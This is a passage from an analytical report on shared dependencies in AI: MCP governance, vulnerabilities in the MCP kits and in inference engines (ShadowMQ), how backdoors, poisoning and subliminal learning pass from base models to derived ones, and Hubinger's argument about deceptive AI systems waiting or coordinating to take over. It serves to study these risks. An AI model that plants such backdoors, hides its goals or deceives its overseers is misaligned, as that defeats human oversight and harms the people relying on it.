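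The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that lock-in causes much lasting harm. They argued that if a better design would benefit everyone a great deal, someone could profit by organising the switch. They also disputed the evidence that the QWERTY keyboard had beaten a superior layout, which is the standard example of lock-in. Their argument is strongest for defects that users can see. A security weakness may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and developers who don't know about it won't pay anyone to organise a switch.

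### The Model Context Protocol's first two years

MCP becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Without a shared protocol, a company that wants five AI models to use 20 tools may need 100 separate connectors, one for each combination. With MCP, each model and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 25. The application that contains the model runs a client, and each tool has a server that lists what the tool can do and carries out requests. Each new server makes all the clients more useful, and people have more reason to write servers as the number of clients grows.

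Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as open-source software in November 2024. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's product chief at the time of the transfer, said MCP began as an internal project to solve a problem the company's own teams faced. Within about a year, Anthropic's main rivals supported it. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2025), products with built-in support included ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and MCP had 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million development kit downloads a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year.

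Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems download the same kit again each time they rebuild a program. But use has also grown. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls to tools made through OpenAI's systems in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. These figures all come from organisations that promote the protocol, but the NSA, which doesn't promote it, also found it in finance, law and software development.

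Protocols that let AI agents communicate with each other also consolidated. Google introduced A2A in April 2025, and by August IBM had merged its rival protocol into it, as AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) recounts.

Nobody has shown that MCP beat a better design, as Arthur's inferior winner does, but it resembles protocol A in one respect. The NSA compared MCP with early web protocols, which were also flexible and loosely specified, and judged that MCP's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model". Authorisation, the check on who may use a server, and most record-keeping are optional in MCP. That makes it quick to adopt but leaves each developer to add the missing protection.

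### Who controls the protocol now

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that looks after much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, which each contributed a project too. The fund's announcement listed eight top-tier "Platinum" members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Other projects have joined since, including A2A.

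Each Platinum member has one seat on the foundation's technical committee. In July 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation listed Anthropic's representative as chair and Microsoft's as co-chair. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) says the committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals from them. It does not decide what goes into the protocol. David Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, chairs the separate governing board, which decides on budgets, recruits members and approves new projects. The protocol's own announcement of the transfer said, "For MCP little changes," and individual projects kept full control of their technical direction.

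MCP's maintainers decide what it contains. Under the Model Context Protocol rules in force in December 2026, two lead maintainers have the final say. Either can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers, the experts who steer the specification. Lead maintainers hold the role for life, according to the Model Context Protocol project's description of it. Both current leads, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky was appointed in April 2026, four months after the transfer, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The same post announced Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services as a core maintainer. OpenAI's Nick Cooper is also a core maintainer and sits on the foundation's governing board.

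The Linux Foundation told The Stack that it holds the trademarks and that "no single member can steer things unilaterally." That is true of the foundation, where Anthropic has one vote among several, but only formally true of the protocol. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so Delimarsky, who used to work at Microsoft, would keep his if he changed jobs again. But as long as both lead maintainers work for Anthropic, two of its employees can block any change to a standard its competitors rely on.

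The transfer did move some power. Anthropic can no longer withdraw or sell the name. Any amendment to the project's rules needs approval from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, and from two-thirds of the core maintainers. The maintainers' vote is the less independent check, since only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment and the lead maintainers can remove the people who vote on it.

Developers who dislike a decision can also leave, because the licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it separately. A new protocol with different messages would start with no adopters and have to compete with more than 10,000 existing servers, which is the kind of lock-in Arthur described. A new kit that sends the same messages would work with all the existing servers from the first day, so a bad decision about the kits is easier to escape than one about the protocol.

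### An unsafe default in the official kits

The most serious public dispute about MCP's safety so far has been about the kits. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described what the company considered a critical vulnerability in Anthropic's official kits in every programming language. OX sells software security products and advertises its protection against the problem on the same page.

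The kits let an AI application connect to a tool locally by starting the tool's server as a program on the same computer. The kit runs whatever program the application's settings name, without checking what it is. This is harmless if the developer chose the program in advance, but some products let users, or text from outside, change those settings. A stranger might then get the product's computer to run a program of their choice, with access to whatever data and passwords the product can reach.

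OX put the scale at more than 150 million downloads, more than 200 open-source projects, more than 7,000 servers reachable from the public internet, and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers in total. The two largest figures are the least informative. 150 million downloads is about six weeks' worth at the rate the protocol's maintainers reported in December, and a product that downloads the kit is exposed only if outsiders can influence the setting. The 200,000 figure is an upper limit, although Computing left out the "up to" in its headline, *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*.

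OX's tests on named products are better evidence. Its researchers ran their own commands on six live platforms and sent developers more than 30 reports. They listed ten affected products, most with flaws rated critical. When OX published the list, three of the products had a fix, one had a warning from its developer, and six had only been reported to their developers. The programming tools OX found vulnerable included Anthropic's own Claude Code, but attacks on all of them except Windsurf required some action by the user.

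According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected" and declined to change the design. It considered the default secure and developers responsible for checking inputs. There is a good argument for this. A function that starts programs has to be told which program to start, and most programming languages have included such a function for decades. If a website passes a stranger's text to it, programmers usually consider that a bug in the website.

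OX Security replies that too many developers made the same mistake for it to be only their fault. According to OX's technical account, the function doesn't warn developers that its input could be dangerous. OX suggested two changes. The kit could accept only programs from a list the developer had approved, or it could require developers to turn on a setting with "unsafe" in its name before it would start any other program.

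OX is right that a safer default would prevent some accidents, and either change looks easy to make, but neither would fix the problem completely. Flowise, one of the products OX tested, already allowed only certain commands, and OX's researchers got around the restriction in a single step. An approved list in the official kits would need to be stricter. A developer in a hurry can also still turn on a setting with an alarming name.

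The NSA, which has no product to sell, agreed with OX about the danger in its guidance of May 2026. It didn't discuss OX's case by name, but it warned that some MCP products let an attacker's input reach the place where code runs, and it concluded that the protocol's security was "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It advised organisations to check every input and to run each tool in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. The agency thus accepts, at least for now, that the people who deploy MCP will have to deal with the danger.

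Since then the project has stated its position more clearly without adopting OX's view. The Model Context Protocol security policy, as of July 2026, warns that the local connection "is not a sandbox". It treats a server's ability to run code on the computer that starts it as expected, and makes anyone who wants isolation responsible for providing it. The new version of the protocol released that month tightened authorisation, which mainly protects servers that clients reach over a network, but it doesn't settle which programs a kit should allow to start locally.

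### ShadowMQ and the copied code

The MCP kits' default spreads visibly, because every product that uses a kit lists it as a dependency. In November 2025, Oligo Security, which also sells security software, made public a flaw that had spread less visibly. Oligo named it ShadowMQ.

The flaw was in inference engines, the software that runs the models. Large models often run on several machines, which have to send each other data. Some engines packed this data in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, and the receiving machine may carry out those instructions while it unpacks the message. This is acceptable between trusted machines on a closed network, but these engines did it over connections that didn't check who was sending, so anyone who could reach the connection might be able to run code on the receiving machine.

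Oligo first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models. Oligo then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, in the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, in Modular's Max Server and in Sarathi-Serve, a research project at Microsoft. In some cases engineers had copied whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's engineers had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

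Oligo blames the whole pattern on copying. It documents the path from vLLM to SGLang and on to Modular, but it doesn't show in the same detail how the pattern got from Meta's code to NVIDIA's, or whether Meta's engineers were the first to write it. Some of the teams may have made the mistake on their own, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The unsafe function is convenient and comes from a popular library, and Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about functions like it.

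The number of exposed products is also uncertain. Oligo found thousands of connections of the relevant type open to the internet, and some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but not all such connections use pickle. SGLang's own list of adopters includes xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Cursor, though a company running SGLang on a properly closed network would have been in much less danger. Two AI services could have used models from unrelated companies and still shared this flaw, because it was in the software that runs the models.

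### How a repair travels

Engineers who copy code get no notice when someone repairs the original. Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024 by replacing pickle with a format that carries only data. vLLM and NVIDIA fixed their engines seven months later, in May 2025, and Modular followed in June. vLLM made a newer, safe version of its engine the default, NVIDIA added a check on who had sent each message, and Modular switched to another data format. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's repair was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Each team had to learn of the flaw separately, in most cases from Oligo. In the meantime, attentive attackers could learn from Meta's public fix what to look for in other engines.

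A project that imports code still depends on the original. According to OX, the widely used libraries FastMCP and LangChain call the MCP kit's function and pass on its behaviour unchanged. They would pass on a safer default in the same way, so if Anthropic changed the kits, most of the roughly 200 open-source projects that OX counted would only need to install a new version. Without such a change, each project has to write its own fix, which is slow. For example, OX reported the problem to LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, on 11 January 2026, and its maintainers first acknowledged the report on 18 March.

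OX's claim that changing the kits would protect everyone "instantly" is overstated. Many products stay on an old version of a library until someone updates it, partly because new versions can break things. A stricter default would break products designed to let customers choose which programs to run.

A change to the specification reaches furthest, because it also applies to developers who wrote their own code instead of importing a kit, but it takes the longest. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog called the July 2026 version of MCP "the largest revision of the protocol since launch", and that version broke compatibility in several places. The four main kits supported it on the day of release, while the Rust kit was still in beta. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement promised that retired features would keep working for at least another year. This gives companies time to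 update their products, but an unsafe feature retired on the same schedule could also remain in use for that year.

OX's proposals would change only how the kits behave, not the messages, although OX described them as a protocol-level change. The maintainers could therefore adopt them without a new specification, but they would still have to change the kit for each programming language. Under the project's security policy, when someone reports a flaw in one kit, its maintainers check with those of the other kits and try to publish all the repairs together, so that the first repair doesn't expose the unrepaired kits. The engines affected by ShadowMQ belonged to separate organisations, and nobody was responsible for coordinating their repairs.

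### Changing engines behind a common interface

Supporters of MCP have a good reply to the worry about monoculture: a common interface makes it easier to change the engine behind it. In HackerNoon's *MCP Is Here to Save Developers From the AI Agent Glue-Code Nightmare*, a software engineer recalls that replacing GPT-4 with Claude practically meant rewriting the code that managed the tools, because OpenAI and Anthropic described tools in slightly different ways. An MCP server works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so a company with 20 tools and an unreliable model can try another model without rebuilding 20 connectors. When the foundation started, Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, said that open protocols let people build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in".

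So MCP probably makes companies less dependent on any one model while making them all more dependent on MCP. A company that can replace a model quickly is better off when the model gives bad answers. But replacing Claude with Gemini doesn't fix a flaw in the kit, because the new model reaches its tools through the same code. Easy switching also doesn't guarantee variety, since every company may switch to the same model.

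Switching engines is also harder than it looks from the number of connectors. MCP standardizes the format of a request, but not how a model chooses a tool or uses the result. The NSA found that MCP products vary widely in how they interpret the same information. In its example, two travel assistants get the same request, but one connects it to an earlier email about holiday plans and the other treats it as new. A company that changes its engine can keep its connectors, but it should test how the new model uses them.

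## How a base model's flaws reach the products built on it

A company that switches to a new model gets that model's flaws along with its abilities. The number of flaws that reach its customers depends on whether the company uses the model unchanged, fine-tunes a copy, or trains another model on its outputs.

### An unchanged model

A product that calls an unchanged model inherits everything in the weights. The company building the product can add instructions and filters, but the model's supplier decides what those instructions can change. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models compares the company to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency whose rules take precedence over the owner's. For example, an airline can tell its Claude-based assistant not to discuss the weather, but it can't stop the assistant from giving basic safety information when someone's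 life is at risk.

Instructions can hide a flaw without removing it. If a model misreads a certain kind of medical question, an airline's customers will probably never find out, because they ask about flights. A hospital's assistant built on the same model could make the error every day. The hospital might tell the model to pass such questions to a nurse, but that only works if the model recognises the questions it misreads.

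When products use a base model unchanged, its flaws are relatively easy to trace. Anyone who finds an error in one product can put the same question to another product that uses the model. If both make the same mistake, the model is the likely cause.

### What fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuned copy begins with the base model's flaws, but further training can remove some of them and add others. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied both effects on misalignment, here meaning harmful, false or unhelpful answers. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment.

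Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers from one combination and tested them on all the others. The misbehaviour spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A company whose training data contained bad financial advice could therefore end up with a model that gives bad medical advice, and the company wouldn't notice if it tested the model only on finance.

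The repair spread between tasks even more easily than the misalignment had. When the researchers fine-tuned the misaligned models on good answers, data from most cells nearly eliminated the misaligned answers, whichever task had caused them. Companies with ordinary, decent training data may therefore remove a flaw they never knew about. But the researchers had introduced this flaw with a short round of fine-tuning, and flaws from a model's original training may be harder to remove.

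### Flaws that someone planted

Fine-tuning is less dependable against a flaw that someone planted. One such flaw is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Normal tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model passes them.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting poisoned documents on the public web, where AI companies collect much of their training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would be impractical for the largest models. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72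 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' data, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the text.

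It isn't clear how far this applies to commercial products. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Companies also train a new model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of that training. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training it on only clean text. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier training data.

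Studies differ on how well backdoors survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model tuned from a clean base, so a company checking its performance would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor, designed to last, that still worked every time after further training on a closely related task.

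*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) follows backdoors through fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning weakened them most, but some attacks still worked after both stages. According to the paper, a backdoor's survival depends on how firmly the model has learned it and whether the new training happens to push the weights in a direction that weakens it. Ordinary training doesn't target the backdoor, so it can leave the backdoor intact or even strengthen it.

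Since the researchers in all these studies planted the flaws themselves, the results show what is possible but not how often it happens. Such flaws are also hard to detect. One detector, tested on a small model in the 2025 study of persistent backdoors, caught 99% of the inputs that contained the trigger but also flagged 10% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, a company using this detector would get about a thousand false alarms for each trigger it caught.

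Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted, for example by finding wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. If the base model is freely available, they can experiment on it privately before trying a product built on it. An attack that works on the base model has a good chance of working on its fine-tuned copies, because fine-tuning may not remove the weaknesses they inherit. But fine-tuning can weaken an attack, as it did in *MetaBackdoor*, and the product may have filters that the base model lacks. All else being equal, products are most exposed when their developers have changed the base model least.

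### Owls in lists of numbers

Distillation may not leave a base model's flaws behind, even though it copies no weights and the company can remove the teacher's bad answers before training the student. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) found that a trait can pass from teacher to student even when the training data appear unrelated to it.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a GPT-4.1 model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers in a strict format. To make the student, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction. They repeated this with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students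 named their teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, so training on lists of numbers alone can't explain the increase. The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

Misalignment passed to students in the same way. The researchers had a misaligned teacher write lists of numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining numbers were more likely to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another experiment, the researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and had it solve maths problems. They kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment, but the student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

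Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected the filters had missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones came from a teacher with the trait.

A further experiment is better evidence against Hickok's explanation. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a meaningful hint about owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn it too. Traits also did not pass between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a partly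 trained model. Transfer seems to depend on the teacher and student having been trained from the same starting weights.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a single, small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

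A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student model can pick up its teacher's preference for owls by training only on numbers. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a number question is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. To make the teacher, we raise b to 0.1, which also raises its answer to the number question to 0.1. The student still has both weights at 0, so it answers 0. Training it to match the teacher's number raises a and b equally, until each is 0.05 and their sum is 0.1. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student had a different design, its preference for owls might be −b, and the same training would lower it.

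The general argument is similar. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of how much each weight affects each output used in training. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, a small step changes the student's weights by

s = ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

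d · s = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the change that made the teacher had no effect on the outputs used in training. If the student starts from different weights, Jd no longer describes the difference between the two models' outputs, and the argument fails.

The theorem applies to neural networks in general, not only language models. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits even though its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

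But the theorem guarantees only the direction of one small step, not how much of a trait will pass or whether anyone would notice, and real training takes many steps. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts a language model's internal activity in a roughly constant way, and that the student learns a similar shift from the teacher's numbers. When they removed the shift from the teacher before it wrote the lists, the trait almost stopped passing. Different models represent animals in different ways, which would explain why traits don't pass between them.

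Blank and colleagues also found that plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, failed to pass on traits in their experiments. Transfer needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It also appeared only with low-rank training, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. A company that retrains the whole model might therefore see less of the effect.

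### Hidden skills, triggers and cheating

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, that more complex ones need further research, and that how traits pass from teacher to student is unclear. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues later tested more complex traits. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, then had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. They had partly learned the backdoor, although the lists contained neither female names nor French.

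In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess program where cheating was the only way to win. Students trained on its numbers cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Useful skills can also pass from teacher to student. One teacher counted letters accurately, and training a student on its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model did not improve.

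Some of these experiments used conditions that made transfer easier. In the chess experiment and the main French one, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens (the words, parts of words or digits that a model produces one at a time), instead of from the token the teacher chose. When a student was trained only on the tokens the teacher chose, transferring the French backdoor took 50 times as much data, and the backdoor never worked more than 17% of the time. Training on probabilities is realistic if a company can get them from the teacher. But Dubiński and colleagues also strengthened several results by training only certain layers of the model, which they say isn't standard practice.

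A student model can pick up misalignment without training on any text its teacher wrote, so inspecting the teacher's text is not enough to rule out transfer. Askin and colleagues tested a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores how likely each word is. Misalignment passed more strongly this way than when the student trained directly on the teacher's answers. An aligned teacher could also make a misaligned student aligned again.

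Subliminal learning doesn't happen every time, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as apparently brittle. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether five animal preferences could pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and only two passed strongly. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data is not a reliable defence, though, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits often passed anyway. Freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly and made the student worse at the task it was meant to learn. The paper's own method, liminal training, reduced the unwanted traits while keeping much of the improvement on the task.

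In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to find a hidden trait when the developer doesn't know what to look for. The teacher model generates data for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The skills in the data vary from task to task, but a trait of the teacher should change every copy in much the same way. The developer therefore looks for the change that is most consistent across the copies. Exaggerating that change can make a model bring up the hidden trait in unrelated conversations, and removing it suppresses the trait with almost no loss of skill.

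The tests used animal preferences in a model with 7 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the method would find a tendency to deceive. The method also always returns some consistent change, even if there is no trait to find, so a person has to judge what the change does. And the developer needs the student's weights, so a hospital that only calls a model over the internet can't run this check.

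### When the student has a different base

Distillation between unrelated models prevents most of this hidden transfer, but not the visible kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama rather than on R1's own base model. *R1dacted* (2025) tested the six on 10,030 questions about politically sensitive subjects in China, chosen because R1 had either refused to answer them or given a stock reply favourable to China. Very little of R1's political censorship had passed to the smaller models, which censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of these questions.

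A small change to the training data could have changed the result greatly. The researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples for teaching a model to reason. A Qwen model trained on this set gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores changed little. So a student model can learn a flaw from any teacher model if the training data contain examples of it. Filters have a good chance of catching these examples if the developer knows what to look for.

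Other flaws pass through associations too subtle for most filters to catch. In *Subliminal learning across models*, researchers asked Google's Gemma model to answer everyday questions while hiding a fondness for a subject such as Catholicism, New York City or Joseph Stalin. They removed every answer that a keyword search or another AI model flagged as related to the subject. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preferences, though not always precisely. For example, some models trained on the Stalin data came to prefer Lenin.

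One commenter objected to calling this subliminal learning, preferring to keep that name for transfer that doesn't work across models. The researchers said their method isn't strictly subliminal, because the text still has associations with its subject. For example, the New York data included recommendations for public transport as an answer to climate change. Another commenter gave the data to a strong AI model, which often identified the places but missed Catholicism and Ronald Reagan. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) then reported an attack that works whichever model writes the poisoned data and whichever model trains on it. The attack survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

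Apple refined its models on Gemini's outputs, and how Gemini's flaws could have reached them depends largely on which base model Apple started from, which is undisclosed. If the models began as Gemini weights, they could have picked up traits from answers that showed no sign of those traits. If Apple trained its own base model, flaws would have had to pass mainly through the content of the answers, where a good filter might catch them.

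### Hubinger's argument about advanced AI

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that the first advanced AI systems will mostly be copies or close relatives of one another. He therefore expected either all of them or none of them to be aligned, meaning that they pursue what people want from them.

Hubinger argued that training an advanced model costs far more than running one, so whoever trained the first would be able to run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Rival governments and others that couldn't rely on a competitor would probably copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build the next, which could pass on its alignment. By the time less careful developers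 could afford to build something similar, he expected the leading systems to be so far ahead that these latecomers wouldn't threaten humanity's survival.

A commenter replied that systems can share a design without sharing their alignment, because companies will fine-tune them on different data for different jobs. Hubinger answered that he thought fine-tuning matters less once a system is capable enough, because it then mostly determines which task the system does and doesn't change whether it is trying to do what people want.

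Later experiments give some support to both sides. Askin and colleagues made aligned models misaligned with narrow fine-tuning, which is a problem for Hubinger's answer. However, their models were small and they used bad data on purpose. Good data then restored the models, which fits another of the commenter's predictions, that systems will end up similarly aligned because people will work to make them so. Subliminal learning supports Hubinger's point about using one system to build the next, since a model that writes training data for its successor might pass on traits that nobody intended. But this hidden transfer mostly stops if the successor has a new base model.

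### Warning signs, coordination and the first system

If Hubinger is right, people may get less warning of a deceptive AI, one that behaves well only until it can safely stop. A deceptive system with rivals might have to act early, before a system with different goals replaces it or acts first. If all the systems had the same goals, none would have this reason to hurry. They could wait until they were likely to succeed, and the first visible failure might be one people couldn't recover from.

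The commenter listed several ways a warning might still come. A misaligned system might be bad at deception and get caught, or might gamble because its developer was about to replace it. Researchers might also demonstrate the misalignment convincingly, or another AI system might expose it. The commenter thought only the last depends much on having different kinds of system. Hubinger disagreed about the gamble, because a system would lose less by being replaced if its replacement had similar goals. Part of the dispute was over definitions, since Hubinger counted only deception that caused harm in actual use, while the commenter also counted problems researchers find during training.

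Another participant defended Hubinger's conclusion by arguing that if AI systems learn to judge their chances before they become able to take over, they won't try until they are likely to succeed. The commenter asked why they wouldn't deceive people about smaller things first, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money. People do this without any plan to take over the world. The reply was that the company would probably shut the system down, so a patient system might not risk it.

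I find the case for smaller warnings more convincing, because it only takes one system that is impatient or that misjudges its chances.

Sharing a base model also makes any warning more informative. If one copy of a model were deceptive, that would be a reason to examine all the others, just as the cracks at Civaux 1 were a reason to examine its sister reactors. Deception would be harder to find than cracks, though, because a deceptive model could hide it from inspectors.

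Hubinger also expected similar systems to coordinate easily. That would lower the risk of destructive conflict between AI systems, but it would also help misaligned ones act together. The commenter pointed out that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can have conflicting interests if each one cares about itself or serves a different user. Hubinger accepted that aligned systems would have to bargain on behalf of different people, but he thought this much less dangerous than bargaining with a misaligned system. However, copies may fail together without bargaining or even communicating, because copies with the same backdoor will tend to respond to the same trigger.

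The last implication is that aligning the first advanced system is very important, because later ones will probably resemble it. Similarly, in the example of the shared signing key, one failure anywhere was enough to cause disaster. The commenter objected that developers can learn from the first system's failures and build the next one differently, so the first needn't determine whether the rest are aligned. Hubinger replied that organisations often copy what others have done even after its safety problems are known. In a small example of this, some of the inference engines affected by ShadowMQ still had the unsafe code a year after Meta had fixed its own.

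Hubinger's argument currently applies better to each supplier's family of models than to the industry as a whole. Products built on Claude, Gemini and Kimi have different base models, so a hidden trait in one family can't easily spread to the others. Within a family, a flaw in the base model can reach the unchanged model, its fine-tuned copies and any student models that share its starting weights.

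## Outages and updates that hit many products at once

A flaw in a base model can go unnoticed for months, and customers of different products may run into it at different times. But if a shared engine stops working or its owner changes it, every product that depends on it has the same problem at the same time.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, AI services from three competing American companies failed within about 90 minutes of each other. Claude and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), began to fail at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, followed at about 7:43. Outages at any one of these companies are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together, as Walker (2026) pointed out that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

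Only Grok's failure has a firmly established cause. Grok was down for three and a half hours, which SpaceXAI blamed on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent computers from it. The company didn't name the partners or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

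Anthropic is one of those partners. It had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic attributed its own outage to an infrastructure issue. Claude's errors started within minutes of Grok's and affected only some of its models, as one would expect if Anthropic had suddenly lost part of its computing capacity. A failure at the Memphis data centre is therefore the most likely cause, though Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) noted the next day that public information hadn't confirmed a common cause. Claude recovered at 9:16, about 50 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved its work to data centres it uses that belong to other companies, or it may have had a separate problem.

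The cause of OpenAI's outage is less clear. OpenAI reported a routing error, which it fixed at about 8:17, and then a second period of errors. Some people on X guessed that users locked out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits that guess, but a routing error can happen without a surge of new users. According to OpenAI (2026), a change to its own settings seven weeks earlier had sent too much web traffic to a small part of its capacity and disrupted ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. A surge on 3 September might have made a similar mistake worse, but there is no good evidence that it caused one.

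ITPro found that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the most obvious candidates for a shared cause, had reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally. If a failure at the Memphis site did take down both Claude and Grok, they failed together because they used the same hosting provider. Their models come from competing companies, so a customer who compared only the models would have had no reason to expect a joint failure.

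Other outages also began in the systems that support the model. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 23 July 2026 an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes that were still in use. The provider's automatic defence against floods of junk traffic then began blocking real traffic, which caused a second round of failures. Two days later, an incompatible settings update disrupted an internal sign-in service, and OpenAI (2026) recorded errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the service other companies use to call its models.

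### Counting bad days

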